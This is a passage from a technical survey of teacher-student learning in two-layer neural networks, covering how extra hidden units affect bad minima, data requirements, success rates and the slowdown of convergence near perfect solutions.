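Convexity in A does not by itself rule out bad minima in W, because a student with K units can only produce matrices of rank K or less. Once K reaches the input dimension d, this limit disappears, and a short argument shows that every local minimum is global:

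- If the units span all d directions, a zero gradient in W forces a zero gradient in A. For a convex loss, that means a global minimum.
- If they span fewer directions, the student has a spare unit. Replacing w₁ and w₂ by cos φ · w₁ + sin φ · w₂ and −sin φ · w₁ + cos φ · w₂ leaves the sum of their squared outputs unchanged, and a series of such rotations can turn one unit into zero. That unit can then grow in any direction. If no direction lowers the loss, convexity implies that no other matrix A does either.

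Rotating two ReLU units into each other changes the output, so a ReLU student can't use rotation to free up a zero unit. A zero unit would make any bad ReLU minimum unstable too, but without one the student can be stuck at a bad minimum with all its units in use.

*Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) proves that gradient flow drives the training loss to zero if K ≥ d and the starting weights are drawn from any distribution with a density. It also cites earlier proofs that all local minima are global when K exceeds √(2n), where n is the number of examples.

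With infinite data, K ≥ M is enough, so the student does not need K ≥ d. The population loss is then proportional to tr(D²) + ½(tr D)², where D = A − A*. Suppose that K ≥ M and the student is at a stationary point with positive loss. If it has a spare unit, the argument above shows how to lower the loss. If it doesn't, its units span K directions but miss at least one that the teacher uses, so they must include one that the teacher does not use. Turning the student's weight from the unused direction towards the missing one lowers the loss. Every bad stationary point is therefore a saddle or a maximum. The widths in the next results are needed because the data are finite.

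### How many examples a wide student needs

Zero training loss does not mean that the student has copied the teacher, because several matrices A may fit the same examples. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimate that, for M below d, the teacher's matrix becomes the only solution at about

n = d(M + 1) − M(M + 1)/2

examples. The formula counts unknowns. Since A has no negative eigenvalues and A* has rank M, the difference D has at most M negative eigenvalues. The remaining d − M directions can be chosen so that their block of D is diagonal. This leaves d − M numbers on that diagonal, M(d − M) in the block that links the two groups, and M(M + 1)/2 in the last block. With d = 100 and M = 3, the total is 394, far below the 5,050 numbers in a general symmetric matrix.

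The proof of the threshold covers only M = 1, in the limit of large d. Below 2d examples, other solutions almost certainly exist, and above 2d there is a positive probability that none do. For larger M the formula is a heuristic, though it fits simulations with input dimensions of 4, 8 and 16.

Width also helps when M = 1. The paper compares its threshold of 2d examples with a numerical study in which a student with a single unit needed about 7d to find the same teacher. The population loss has no bad minima at either width, so the extra units help by making the loss on a limited sample easier to descend.

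### Between the teacher's width and the input dimension

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) calculated the outcome of gradient flow when M and K are fixed fractions of a large d and the number of examples grows as d². In the limit of infinite data, a student with K ≥ M recovers the teacher as the weight penalty goes to zero. This limit agrees with earlier work by Martin, Bach and Biroli (2024), who studied gradient flow on the population loss for students with fewer units than inputs.

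In the finite-data analysis, which adds a penalty on the squared lengths of the student vectors, training ends at a matrix that can be built from the teacher's. Random symmetric noise is added to the teacher's matrix, every eigenvalue is lowered by the same amount q, and only the K largest eigenvalues that are still positive are kept. The noise is stronger when there are fewer examples or when the student's final error is larger, so its strength and q have to be solved for together.

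This description gives a threshold, κ_min, which is the fraction of eigenvalues that stay positive if the student has at least d units. When K is above κ_min·d, the student has enough units to keep all of these eigenvalues. Gradient flow then ends at the same solution as with K ≥ d, which is the global minimum over all matrices without negative eigenvalues.

The table applies the formulas to a teacher with M = 0.3d, exact labels and a vanishingly small penalty. It scales the results to d = 100, although the formulas are strictly valid only for large d.

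| Student width K | Examples needed to recover the teacher |
|---|---|
| 30 (equal to M) | about 2,550 |
| 54 (κ_min·d) or more | about 3,270 |

Extra units therefore raise the amount of data needed by about 28%, but only up to K = 54. For M = 1, by contrast, the wide student needed fewer examples. The two cases differ in the teacher's width and in the use of a penalty, so neither shows a general rule about how width affects the data needed.

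κ_min is the point beyond which extra width no longer matters, and falling below it does not necessarily mean getting stuck. A separate analysis of noisy training, in the limit where the noise vanishes, suggests that narrower students also reach the best solution available at their width.

None of these thresholds is fully proved. Martin and colleagues replace the matrix xxᵀ of each example with a random Gaussian one and assume that the early stages of training eventually stop affecting the later ones. Their predictions closely match simulations at d = 100. For the same teacher and K ≥ d, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of only 2,635 examples. Martin and colleagues use a slightly different activation, which subtracts the average output, but the gap is another reason to treat the simpler count as a rough lower bound when M is large.

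### Training on fresh examples

The infinite-data case also describes one-pass training, in which the student sees each example only once. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, for fixed K and M as the input dimension grows. With a small learning rate, the student follows the population loss, and it ends at zero error whenever K ≥ M.

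Training first spends a long time on a plateau where the student vectors are nearly orthogonal to the teacher's. The calculated curvature there shows that the plateau is a saddle. If the learning rate is scaled with K, the overlaps with the teacher grow on a timescale that depends only on M, and extra units change only a prefactor. For M = 3, increasing K from 3 to infinity multiplies the early drop in loss by only 1.6.

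The global minima here form a continuous set of dimension KM − M(M + 1)/2, because the student can rotate its units into one another. For M = 3, the dimension is 3 at equal width (K = 3) and 12 at K = 6. With orthonormal ReLU teachers, by contrast, the global minima at K = M are isolated points.

### Counting solutions and critical points

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, took a combinatorial approach. They considered smooth activations with trained readout weights and a teacher that a student of width M can copy in only one way, apart from renumbering. A wider student can copy it in many ways, which form flat sets called affine subspaces. By splitting units, it can also reproduce the critical points (points with zero gradient) of networks narrower than the teacher. Each such critical point, with r distinct units,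 produces

G(r, K) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) · C(r, i) · i^K, for i from 1 to r,

critical subspaces at width K, where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. This is the number of ways to assign K student units to r groups with none left empty.

If M = 4 and each narrower network has exactly one critical point, then at K = 4 a three-unit critical point requires two student units to act as one. There are 6 ways to choose the pair and 6 ways to assign the resulting three groups, which gives 36 subspaces. The two-unit and one-unit critical points add 14 and 1, for a total of 51, compared with only 4! = 24 copies of the perfect solution.

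With one more student unit, the subspaces of perfect solutions now outnumber the critical subspaces. There are 150 + 30 + 1 = 181 critical subspaces and 240 + 120 = 360 subspaces of perfect solutions. In 240 of these 360, two student units share a teacher unit. In the other 120, one student unit is switched off because its readout weight is zero.

Larger teachers need more extra units before perfect solutions outnumber these critical points. On the same assumption, the crossover from the exact formulas falls between K = 12 and 13 for M = 10 and between K = 41 and 42 for M = 30, so a rule of thumb of 1.5M is slightly high at these sizes. For very large teachers, the crossover approaches about 1.47M. This limit depends on the assumption, and would be about 1.68M with ten critical points at each narrower width.

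This crossover does not predict when training becomes reliable. Subspaces have no volume, and the share of starting points that end in one depends on the size of its basin of attraction. If the critical points are saddles, they may slow training without stopping it. The count also leaves out bad minima that use M or more distinct units. The six-unit ReLU minimum is one of these, since its six units all point in different directions and no narrower network can reproduce it.

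Actual success rates confirm that the two measures can disagree. Şimşek and colleagues trained students from 50 random starts for a teacher with M = 4. At K = 5, where the count already favours perfect solutions by two to one, only some of the starts succeeded, while students with 45 units succeeded consistently. The opposite mismatch appears in Huang and colleagues' ReLU runs with M = 17 and K = 19. Critical subspaces outnumber perfect ones by more than five to one at those widths, yet 99.63% of the runs reached the global minimum. (The count does not strictly apply to ReLU units, which have an additional scaling symmetry.)

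The classification is more useful for interpreting a trained student. In another experiment with M = 4 and a specially chosen smooth activation, all 50 students with K = 10 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of their 500 units either copied a teacher unit or belonged to a group whose readout weights cancelled, so the excess units could be removed. Sareen and colleagues mention later work that used this clustering to recover a teacher's weights.

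### A finite guarantee for ReLU teachers

*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2021) proves a guarantee at finite width for teachers with orthogonal vectors and positive readout weights. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the number of examples is polynomial in M and d. The paper also changes the loss and the training method.

They added a penalty λ Σⱼ |aⱼ||wⱼ|, where aⱼ is the readout weight of student unit j. The penalty favours solutions with few active directions. For small enough λ, the best solution has exactly M of them, each close to a teacher vector, and the squared errors in direction add up to at most a constant times Mλ². The student can therefore be much wider than the teacher and still end up with the teacher's structure. In a two-dimensional example with M = 2 and K = 15, units that started near a teacher vector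 moved to one, and those that started far away shrank to zero.

Finding this solution requires a modified gradient descent in which each unit's step size is

s · |aⱼ||wⱼ| / (aⱼ² + |wⱼ|²)

for a small constant s. The proof has two stages. While the loss is high, the student needs so many units that some are already close to each teacher vector, and the units must not turn far before the loss has fallen. After that, the student is close enough to the solution for a local convergence argument to take over.

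The first stage makes the required width enormous. K must be at least a constant times exp(1/s²)/s, and the theorem allows only small values of s. Even at s = 0.1, exp(1/s²)/s is about 2.7 × 10⁴⁴. The starting directions must also cover the sphere closely, which requires exponentially many units in d. Akiyama and Suzuki suggest that far fewer units may suffice if training can find the teacher directions by itself, but they don't prove this.

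Their experiment used M = 5, d = 5 and 100 examples. The student with K = 5 did not reach the global minimum, but the one with K = 100 learned the teacher well. This is limited evidence about width relative to the teacher, because the wide student also had as many hidden units as training examples, which makes any labels easier to fit.

The table compares the conditions and guarantees.

| Activation | Width required | Data assumption | What is guaranteed |
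|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with each weight written as θ\|θ\| | Infinite | Inputs with finite variance | A global minimum, if the flow converges and a smoothness condition holds (Chizat and Bach) |
| Quadratic | K ≥ M | Infinite Gaussian data | No bad minima, by the argument above |
| Quadratic | K ≥ d | Finite Gaussian sample | Zero training loss from almost every start; copying the teacher needs enough examples (Sarao Mannelli and colleagues) |
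| Quadratic, with a weight penalty | K ≥ κ_min·d | Gaussian sample that grows as d² | The same solution as with K ≥ d; calculated and simulated, not proved (Martin and colleagues) |
| Smooth, with trained readout weights | K above roughly 1.5M, if each narrower width has one critical point | A teacher with a unique minimal copy | More subspaces of perfect solutions than of counted critical points; no guarantee for training (Şimşek and colleagues) |
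| ReLU, with a sparsity penalty and modified steps | At least a constant times exp(1/s²)/s | Finite sample, uniform on a sphere; orthogonal teacher | A close copy of the teacher, with high probability (Akiyama and Suzuki) |

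## How far does the benefit depend on the teacher and the training method?

Small orthonormal teachers are unusually easy to copy. At K = M = 4, none of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs got stuck. In *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues trained equal-width students on a different four-unit teacher, and only 2 of 1,024 copied it. The failure rate at equal width and the number of extra units needed to lower it therefore both depend heavily on the teacher.

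### Teachers with similar units are harder

Sandbrink and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher. Their students had trainable biases and readout weights and learned from 10,000 Gaussian inputs.

| Teacher | Directions of the units | Biases | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dissimilar | As far apart as possible, avoiding exact opposites | Random, between −2/3 and 2/3 | Half +1, half −1 |
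| Standard | Random | Zero | Random, of either sign |
| Least dissimilar | All within 22.5° of one direction | Evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5 | All +1 |

For M = 4 and two inputs, converged runs that miss the success threshold of 10⁻¹⁸ end with losses far above it, so its exact value hardly matters. The next table gives the success rates for ReLU students with two inputs and K = M. Each rate is out of 1,500 runs, except in the last row.

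| M | Most dissimilar | Standard | Least dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.7% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 48.3% | 31.1% |
| 8 | 50.5% (757 runs) | 27.1% (407 runs) | 7.6% (114 runs) |
| 16 | 8 of 267 | 30 of 289 | 3 of 302 |

At M = 8, students copied the most dissimilar teachers more than six times as often as the least dissimilar ones. The order changes at M = 16, but only about a fifth of those runs finished, and these may not be typical. At M = 4, increasing the inputs from two to eight raised the success rate from 65% to 82% for the most dissimilar teachers and from 31% to 63% for the least dissimilar.

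Dissimilar teachers give random students a better start. Take two teacher vectors v₁ and v₂ and two random student vectors w₁ and w₂. The student units can pair with the teacher units in two ways, and the total overlaps of the two pairings differ by

(w₁ − w₂)·(v₁ − v₂).

Both pairings have an average overlap of zero, so the expected overlap of the better one is half the average absolute difference between their overlaps. This is proportional to the distance between v₁ and v₂. For unit vectors in the plane at an angle θ, the expected overlap of the better pairing is (8/π²) sin(θ/2), which is 0.81 for opposite teacher vectors and 0.31 for teacher vectors 45° apart.

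### Units that leave the data

In these experiments, a failed student often has a ReLU unit whose kink has moved outside the range of the data. For a unit with weight vector w and bias b, the kink is at a distance −b/|w| from the origin, measured along w. Once the kink lies beyond all the examples, the unit is either inactive or active on all of them. An inactive unit has no gradient, and a unit that is always active computes a linear function, so it has no gradient either once the network has no constant or linear error left. At K = M, losing one unit this way usually leaves a teacher unit without a copy.

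An always-active unit's kink can move back into the data while some linear error remains. If the kink is far away, its return depends mainly on whether w is growing, because a longer w moves the kink's position, −b/|w|, towards the origin. w grows if the readout weight has the right sign for this to reduce the error; otherwise w shrinks and the kink moves further out.

In Sandbrink and colleagues' experiments with one teacher unit and one student unit, no student whose readout weight started with the wrong sign succeeded, whatever its starting angle. Multiplying the readout weight a by a positive factor has the same effect on a ReLU unit's output as multiplying w and b by that factor. Gradient flow therefore conserves the difference between a² and |w|² + b². Both started at 0.01 in these experiments, so they stayed equal. The readout weight could change sign only if the entire unit first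 shrank to zero, which gradient flow never completes.

Faster readout weights remove this obstacle. If the readout weight a learns ten times faster than w and b, the quantity that stays constant is a²/10 − |w|² − b². The readout weight can then cross zero while w and b keep 95% of their combined starting length. Slower biases also help, because the readout weight has more time to change sign before the kink moves outside the range of the data.

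Sandbrink and colleagues tested the two changes together, speeding up the readout weights and slowing the hidden biases by the same factor. Success rates rose for all three kinds of teacher, mainly because fewer units left the data. Reversing both changes lowered the success rates. Replacing gradient flow with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, did not help.

### Failures inside the data

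Students can also get stuck at minima where every kink lies inside the range of the data, which Sandbrink and colleagues call interior minima. They studied these with two teacher units and two student units, all without biases. They assumed infinite Gaussian data and student readout weights that always take their best values, so the loss depends only on the two student angles. When the teacher's readout weights had opposite signs, some students got stuck with both units pointing along the same teacher vector, and this happened at each of the 16 angles tested between the teacher vectors. When the signs were equal, no student got stuck.

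With finite data and ordinary training, however, students did slightly worse on the equal-sign teachers. This is probably because units moved outside the range of the data, which can't happen with infinite Gaussian data.

Further experiments with larger teachers separated the effects of signs and directions. Giving the most dissimilar teachers equal signs produced many units outside the data, while giving the least dissimilar teachers mixed signs produced more interior minima. Both combinations were only slightly easier than the original least dissimilar teachers. High success rates required both varied directions and varied signs.

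### What extra width adds for hard teachers

All the students that Sandbrink and colleagues tabulated had the same width as their teachers, so the results are a baseline for judging whether extra units help. Martinelli and colleagues also varied the width, using students with K equal to M, 2M, 4M and 8M.

The teachers were deliberately made hard to learn, because random directions tend to be nearly orthogonal and give easy tasks. Many of the teacher units switch on along parallel lines or planes, which divide the input space like a checkerboard. The 150 teachers had 2, 4 or 8 units and between 2 and 32 inputs. The activation was a sum of softplus and a steep sigmoid, chosen because it has no symmetry that would let a student copy a unit in several ways.

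The paper plots most of its results run by run, but gives counts for two teachers.

| Teacher | Student width K | K/M | Perfect copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 4, 4 inputs | 4 | 1 | 0 of 20 |
| M = 4, 16 inputs | 4 | 1 | 2 of 1,024 |
| M = 4, 16 inputs | 32 | 8 | 72 of 128 |

For the teacher with 16 inputs, making the students eight times as wide raised their success rate from 0.2% to 56%. The two experiments used the same amount of computation because one-eighth as many wide students were trained. Training eight narrow students instead of one wide one would give only about a 1.6% chance of at least one success. But 44% of the wide students failed despite having 28 surplus units, whereas two surplus units were nearly always enough for an orthonormal teacher with 17 units.

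Martinelli and colleagues state that students four times as wide as the teacher reliably reach near-zero loss, which holds for many of their teachers but not all. Students of the same width as the teacher could match some teachers, while students twice as wide rarely matched the hardest ones. Extra width helped less as the number of teacher units per input rose. For teachers with at least as many units as inputs, many runs were still improving slowly when they stopped, so some runs recorded as failures might have succeeded with more time.

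The paper's main purpose was to recover the teacher's weights. Its method was to train 10 or 20 wide students for each teacher and look for units that appeared in most of them. With K = 4M, this recovered 118 of the 150 teachers. Each recovery used several students, so this figure is not a success rate for single runs.

Extra width probably also reduces the harm when a unit's kink moves outside the data. In one of Martinelli and colleagues' examples, a 12-unit ReLU student matched a four-unit teacher to a loss of 10⁻¹⁶, although some of its kinks lay outside the data. Units with kinks outside the data added linear functions, which other units cancelled. An equal-width student has no extra units to do this. Neither group counted how often kinks move outside the data at each width above M, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

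### The activation function

Sandbrink and colleagues repeated their experiments with the smooth activation softplus and with tanh, which is S-shaped and symmetric about the origin. The teacher and student always used the same activation. The table gives success rates at K = M = 4.

| Activation | Inputs | Most dissimilar | Standard | Least dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
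| Softplus | 2 | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Tanh | 2 | 82% | 67% | 38% |
| ReLU | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| Softplus | 8 | 91% | 77% | 34% |
| Tanh | 8 | 98% | 98% | 94% |

More dissimilar teachers were easier to learn with every activation function. A smooth activation function was not enough to make training reliable, since softplus students beat ReLU students on the most dissimilar teachers but did much worse on the least dissimilar ones. With M = 8 and two inputs, none of the 1,500 softplus students copied one of the least dissimilar teachers.

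Tanh students did best throughout the table, and symmetry may be part of the reason. Reversing a tanh unit's weights and bias only flips the sign of its output, which a trained readout weight can undo. Reversing a ReLU or softplus unit leaves a linear error instead. The error function (erf) has the same symmetry as tanh, and Huang and colleagues found no anti-aligned units in the erf minima they examined. Their students were still at several different local minima, so eliminating minima with anti-aligned units does not eliminate all local minima.

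An experiment by Martinelli and colleagues suggests that symmetry is not the whole explanation. They trained teachers to recognise handwritten digits, then trained students to copy the teachers' outputs. Students of the same width as the teacher got stuck at high losses with ReLU, softplus and sigmoid activations, but apparently not with tanh. A sigmoid unit has the same symmetry as a tanh unit apart from a constant, so symmetry should have helped the sigmoid students too. Students four times as wide as the teacher reached low losses with all of these activations.

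### Training the readout weights

Huang and colleagues compared several training methods for a teacher with M = 17 orthonormal vectors. The table shows how many of 10,000 runs succeeded. For vectors of fixed length, success means reaching the group of solutions with the lowest loss, even if that loss is well above zero.

| Training method | K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weights fixed at 1 | 13.25% | 64.18% | 77.50% |
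| Readout weights trained | 13.24% | 67.91% | 99.48% |
| Vectors kept at length 1 | 14.12% | 58.35% | Did not settle |
| Vectors kept orthonormal | Did not settle | Did not settle | Did not settle |

Training the readout weights made almost no difference at equal width. The apparent gain of nearly four percentage points at K = 18 is smaller than the difference between Huang and colleagues' counts for fixed readout weights. The large gap at K = 19 is probably not real either, because their better-supported count for fixed readout weights is 99.63%.

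The scaling property of the ReLU would suggest this, since training positive readout weights adds no new functions. It can change the path that training takes, but the path seems to matter little here.

Every teacher unit in Huang and colleagues' comparison had a readout weight of 1. The result does not carry over to teachers with negative readout weights, where a student unit can start with the wrong sign. Huang and colleagues do not report the student's starting readout weights, but the success rates were nearly identical, so wrong signs were probably not a common problem.

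### When stochastic gradient descent behaves the same way

Huang and colleagues also considered stochastic gradient descent with one new example per step. For a large number of inputs d, they described its effect on the overlaps with the gradient-flow equations plus one extra term in the equation for Q:

η² E[1(wᵢ·x > 0) · 1(wₖ·x > 0) · Δ²],

where η is the learning rate and Δ is the teacher's output minus the student's. (With trained readout weights, the term also contains the product of the two units' readout weights.)

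The extra term comes from the randomness of the steps. R is linear in the student's weights, so random steps average out. Q contains products of student weights, and the product of two random steps can have a nonzero average. This adds a term proportional to η², while the ordinary gradient term is proportional to η. If η tends to zero as d grows, the extra term becomes negligible and training follows gradient flow to the same minima. Smaller steps require more examples, since one unit of gradient-flow time takes about d/η of them.

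If η stays fixed as d grows, the extra term remains. It is zero at a perfect solution, where Δ is zero for every input. At a bad minimum, it is positive on the diagonal of Q, except in the entries for inactive units. Larger steps might therefore move students out of some bad minima but not out of perfect solutions. Huang and colleagues did not report success rates in this regime, so this is untested here.

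### Fixing the lengths of the vectors

Theoretical studies often fix every student vector at length 1 to simplify the equations. This does little harm when the student has as many units as the teacher and the teacher vectors also have length 1. If the student has extra units, however, the constraint prevents it from copying the teacher exactly, because the extra units cannot shrink to zero and several units cannot split the length of one teacher vector between them.

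When student units have length 1, adding one can make the best possible solution worse. The pair formula for the loss shows this in the smallest case, a teacher with one unit. One student unit can copy the teacher exactly, giving zero loss. With two student units, the lowest possible loss is 0.15, reached when they lie on opposite sides of the teacher vector, each about 43° from it.

For M = 17 and K = 19, the lowest loss that Huang and colleagues found was about 0.355. The student matched all 17 teacher vectors almost perfectly, but its two extra units still added unwanted output. This loss is about 13 times the average for Safran and Shamir's stuck students at K = M = 17, whose vectors could change length.

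Because the loss cannot reach zero, Huang and colleagues raised the threshold for success at K = M + 1 from 0.01 to between 0.1 and 0.123. They did so after looking at the distribution of final losses.

| M | K = M | K = M + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.77% | 97.27% |
| 3 | 99.85% | 51.05% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 98.66% |
| 6 | 100.00% | 97.12% |
| 8 | 95.13% | 98.48% |
| 12 | 50.05% | 89.42% |
| 17 | 14.12% | 58.34% |

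The fall at M = 3 is large, but neither neighbouring teacher width shows anything similar. The threshold at M = 3 was 0.11, which may have separated solutions with almost the same loss. For teachers with eight or more units, an extra unit made students more likely to reach the lowest-loss group, much as it does when the lengths are free. An extra unit can therefore improve the odds of reaching the best solution even when it makes that solution worse.

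Requiring the student vectors to remain orthonormal is even more restrictive. A two-unit student could still learn a two-unit teacher, but at K = M = 17 every run ended with a loss between about 0.18 and 0.30. The losses did not fall on discrete levels, and no student unit clearly matched a teacher unit. Huang and colleagues suggest that units need to become correlated during training before they can specialise, and the constraint prevents this correlation.

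The losses suggest that these students learned something meaningful, contrary to the paper's conclusion. An orthonormal student whose vectors are unrelated to the teacher's has a loss of about 5.8. If its vectors span the same space as the teacher's and have the same sum, but are otherwise random, the pair formula gives a loss of about 0.17. The students therefore seem to have found the right space and nearly the right sum without matching individual units to teacher vectors.

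### Very small starting weights can waste the extra width

In the runs counted by Safran and Shamir and by Huang and colleagues, the student vectors started with a length of about 1. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied much smaller starting weights in networks whose readout weights are also trained. A tiny unit changes direction at a rate that does not depend on its size, but takes a long time to grow large enough to affect the output. Most units therefore settle into a few directions before the loss has changed much, and a wide network then behaves like a narrow one.

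The directions depend on the function

G(w) = E[y ReLU(w·x)],

where y is the correct output. Units with positive readout weights turn so as to increase G, and units with negative ones turn so as to decrease it. They slow down near directions where turning no longer changes G.

For a teacher with orthonormal vectors and Gaussian inputs, the only two such directions are along the sum of the teacher vectors and exactly opposite to it. Let rⱼ be the cosine of the angle between the unit and teacher vector j. At such a direction, (π/2 + arcsin rⱼ)/rⱼ must be the same for every j, and the squares of the cosines add up to at most 1. Only equal cosines satisfy both conditions. Units with positive readout weights turn towards the sum, so at first even a very wide student has only one useful direction.

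With infinite data, the units need not stay bunched together. If a student has a single unit pointing along the sum, that unit's best length is about 7.6 for M = 17, which satisfies the condition in Safran and colleagues' splitting theorem. Some pair of units can then lower the loss by turning away from each other. Finite data may keep the units together, and Boursier and Flammarion report that the groups in their experiments mostly persisted throughout training.

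They proved a stronger result for a regression problem with a linear target and noisy labels. If the starting weights are small enough and the number of examples is at least of order d³ log d, the trained network is close to the ordinary least-squares solution, whatever its width. The network does not reach the lowest training loss, but it predicts new data better than one that also fits the noise. Missing the global minimum helps here, whereas in a noiseless teacher-student problem it means the student has not fitted the teacher's outputs exactly.

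Small starting weights can also make training fail. Boursier and Flammarion's earlier paper, *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), proves that for some datasets such weights lead training to a stationary point that is not a global minimum. It suggests that an intermediate scale may best balance reaching a global minimum with predicting new data well. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues' 50-unit network got stuck from the smaller of two starting scales but not from the larger. Nobody seems to have measured how much one or two extra units help at different starting scales.

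### Width changes the curvature at the start

Extra units can also change the curvature of the loss before training begins. In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) studied units that square their inputs, with K and M fixed and a very large number of inputs d. They asked how many examples it takes before the direction of lowest curvature at a random starting point has some overlap with the teacher vectors.

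The loss divides each squared error by y + c, where y is the teacher's output and c is a positive constant that limits the influence of extreme outputs. The student's output ŷ is the average of its squared hidden units. At a random start, each example adds two terms to the loss's curvature with respect to a single unit's weights, along that example's input. One is proportional to (ŷ − y)/(y + c), and the other is positive and shrinks as the number of hidden units K grows.

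In a narrow student, ŷ varies from example to example for reasons unrelated to the teacher, and this noise hides the teacher's directions. In a very wide student, averaging over many units brings ŷ close to 1 for every example, so the contribution becomes (1 − y)/(y + c). Inputs with large teacher outputs then lower the curvature, and these inputs tend to lie along the teacher vectors.

For unlimited width, the curvature becomes informative at M(c + 1)/2 examples per input dimension. This threshold falls to M/2 as c approaches zero, which is the least data from which any method can recover some information about the teacher. With M = 1 and input dimension d, that is d/2 examples. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that a wide student needs 2d examples, four times as many, before the teacher is the only solution.

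At finite widths, an extra unit usually lowers the amount of data required. The small exceptions occur near the width where the overlap begins to jump from zero to a positive value at the threshold instead of growing gradually. In the cases with a jump, the informative direction appears before the predicted threshold when the number of inputs is realistic. An estimate of the required data that allows for this falls steadily as K rises, so the exceptions probably matter little in practice.

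Annesi and colleagues analysed only the starting point of training and did not measure how often training succeeds. A direction towards the teacher should help gradient descent at first, but the student could still get stuck later. They do not establish how extra width affects the curvature where training slows down.

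## Do extra units slow the last stretch of training?

Extra units make a student more likely to reach a perfect solution, but they can make the last stretch of training much slower. When the student and teacher have the same width, the loss near a perfect solution falls exponentially. If two student units share one teacher vector, the loss falls only as the inverse cube of the training time. Experimenters can then mistake a run that is slowly converging to a perfect solution for a failed one.

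### Two units sharing one teacher vector

Safran and colleagues proved that, for orthonormal teachers and K = M, the loss at every global minimum has curvature of at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. The loss is therefore strongly convex near these minima, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive number. Under gradient flow, the loss there falls at least as fast as about exp(−0.18t), or tenfold every 13 units of time.

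This property disappears as soon as K exceeds M. The smallest example has one teacher vector v of length 1 and two student units. The perfect solutions, w₁ = αv and w₂ = (1 − α)v with α between 0 and 1, form a line segment. The slowdown comes from directions that lead away from this segment. The flat direction along the segment does no harm, because training only has to reach some point on it.

Suppose w₁ = ½v + εu and w₂ = ½v − εu, where u has length 1 and is orthogonal to v. The two vectors still add up to v, so the only error is the thin ridge of extra output from the splitting test. The ridge's height and width are both proportional to ε, which makes the squared error proportional to ε³. The pair formula gives

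L ≈ 4ε³/(3π).

Each unit is then at an angle of about 2ε to v. The table compares this pair with a single student unit of length 1 at the same angle.

| Angle to the teacher vector | Loss with one student unit | Loss with two student units |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 7.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1° | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1° | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, found the same difference for units that output the absolute value of their input. The loss is proportional to the square of the angle when there is one student unit and to the cube of the angle when there are two.

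A flatter loss also has a weaker gradient. Proofs of fast convergence often use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires half the squared length of the gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the loss. In the two-unit example, the ratio of these quantities is 3ε/π, which shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher. Another common condition, one-point strong convexity, requires the pull towards the minimum to grow in proportion to the distance from it, but here it grows only as ε². Safran and colleagues proved that both conditions fail near every global minimum with no zero units, for any K above M.

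The loss is not even convex near a perfect solution. Suppose both student units point in the same direction, slightly away from v. On the hyperplane where they switch on, the student outputs zero, but the teacher's output is positive on half of it. The student's output is therefore too low there on average, so by the splitting test the loss curves downwards as the units move apart. Such points exist arbitrarily close to the solution.

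These difficulties affect only some directions. Safran and colleagues considered a student with the same number of units for each teacher vector. If every unit moves slightly at right angles to its teacher vector, the loss still curves upwards unless the movements of units that share a teacher vector nearly cancel. They also proved that gradient descent with added noise converges for functions with a similar property, but they only conjectured that the ReLU loss has the exact property needed.

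### How much longer training takes

In the two-unit example, the gradient-flow formula gives dε/dt ≈ −2ε²/π. After a long time, ε is therefore about π/(2t), and the loss is

L ≈ π²/(6t³).

With one student unit, the curvature at the minimum is ½ in every direction, so the loss falls as exp(−t). The next table uses these formulas to estimate how long gradient flow takes to reduce the loss from 0.001 to a smaller target.

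| Target loss | Time with one student unit | Time with two student units |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 7 | 106 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14 | 1,170 |
| 10⁻¹² | 21 | 11,800 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 35 | 1.2 million |

With a step size of 0.1, the last row corresponds to about 350 steps for one unit and 12 million for two.

Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved that random starts lead to this slow convergence for every K ≥ 2 when M = 1. Earlier work had shown that one student unit reaches a loss of at most exp(−Ω(T)) after T steps, where Ω(T) means at least a constant times T. With two or more, Xu and Du's upper bound for gradient descent is proportional to T⁻³. For gradient flow they also proved a lower bound,

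L(t) ≥ (Γ₁t + Γ₂)⁻³,

where Γ₁ and Γ₂ do not depend on time. Both results hold with high probability if the starting weights are small enough and the input dimension is at least of order log K.

Plain gradient descent on ReLU students of practical width generally lacks guarantees. The upper bound is an exception that holds for any finite K, but only with a one-unit teacher, which an equal-width student can already learn.

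Xu and Du divide training into three phases. The student units first turn towards the teacher vector v while they are still short. They then grow until their combined length along v nearly matches the teacher's. In the last phase, the remaining differences between them perpendicular to v disappear. Xu and Du prove the lower bound by tracking the sum of these differences over all pairs of units, which shrinks no faster than 1/t. If all the student units start out identical, there are no such differences and they behave like a single unit, but a random start almost never produces this.

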